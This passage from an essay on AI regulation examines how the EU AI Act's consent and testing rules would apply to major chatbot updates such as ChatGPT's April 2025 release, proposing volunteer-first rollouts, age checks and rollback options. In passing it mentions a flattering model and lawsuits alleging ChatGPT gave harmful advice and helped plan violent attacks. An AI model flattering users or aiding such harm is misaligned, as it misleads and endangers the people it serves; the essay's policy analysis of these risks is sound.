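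Under Article 61, the developer must get people's consent after explaining the test's purpose, its duration and any inconvenience it may cause, and telling them how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They may refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can have their personal data deleted. The developer must record their consent and give them a copy. Law enforcement may test without consent when asking for it would defeat the test, but then neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people involved.

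None of this would have applied to the April update. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product that was already on the market, and ordinary conversation isn't one of the listed uses. Other parts of the Act require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, but not to ask users before changing a model. An employer testing software that ranks 200 job applicants may therefore need more consent than a company changing how a chatbot talks to 500 million people.

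The reversibility requirement would also be hard to apply to a chatbot. An employer can put a rejected applicant back on the list. A chatbot user can ignore bad advice, but if she has already left her husband because of it, the company can't undo that.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement does not seem to affect Articles 60 and 61, which are in a separate chapter that was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But until the high-risk duties apply, a company can put most of these systems on the market without meeting them, so it has little reason to go through a supervised test first.

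In the Act's regulatory sandboxes, a public authority supervises the test. If the developer follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities won't fine it for breaking the Act, but the developer remains liable under ordinary law for any damage the test does to third parties. This seems a fair division of risk, because an honest developer can report a mistake without fear of a fine, and a victim can still get compensation if she can prove the cause and the developer can pay.

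### Consent from hundreds of millions of people

A developer can get much closer to informed consent from a smaller number of people than from all its users. Accepting a product's terms of service once isn't informed consent to every later version, and if each update came with a consent form, almost everyone would click through it.

A gradual release could begin with volunteers, as OpenAI proposed with its alpha phase. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *People are getting hurt* (2026). If one in a thousand volunteered, OpenAI would have 900,000 testers. If each tester had a single conversation, a fault that appeared in one conversation in 10,000 would show up about 90 times. That is enough data for most purposes, so a developer can hardly claim to need unwitting users.

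Volunteers would differ from other users, though. They would probably be keener on AI and better at spotting its mistakes, or they might enjoy a flattering model even more than other people do. After the volunteers, the developer would need to test the model on a random sample of ordinary adults, starting well below 1% of users, since 1% would be 9 million people. The developer could tell these users in a notice that the version is new, what hasn't yet been checked and how to switch back. People would soon stop reading the notices if every small change had one, but they might read them if they appeared only for major updates, of which OpenAI made five in about a year.

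Keeping minors out of these early stages requires a way to identify them. OpenAI says it estimates users' ages and gives the more protective version to anyone it is unsure about (Gold, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it’s unsafe for children*). That is the right default, but it will miss some minors. Suppose 5% of 900 million users are minors and the tool recognises 95% of them. It would still treat more than 2 million minors as adults. For an early test, it would be safer to admit only people whose age the company has confirmed. They would have to prove their age once, and everyone else would keep the old version a little longer.

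Teenagers would then need a separate test, with their parents' consent and a supervisor who could intervene. Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter* (2025) quotes a 2025 California bill that called it a "reckless social experiment" to let children use companion chatbots without adequate protection. A supervised study of a few hundred teenagers would not be reckless, though it would still be an experiment.

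People can only withdraw from a test if they have something to go back to. OpenAI still had the previous GPT-4o when it released the April 2025 update, and could have let users choose it from the first day instead of waiting until it had to return everyone to it. Keeping two versions running costs money, and the older one may also have faults. In its lawsuit, Florida blames GPT-4o for harm that happened before the April update, so the version OpenAI restored had not been proven safe. If a developer knows that the old model has a dangerous fault, it should replace that model and tell users why.

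None of these measures would do much to protect bystanders. Several of the suits allege that ChatGPT helped people plan violent attacks, and a developer should test for that fault before giving any member of the public access, even volunteers.
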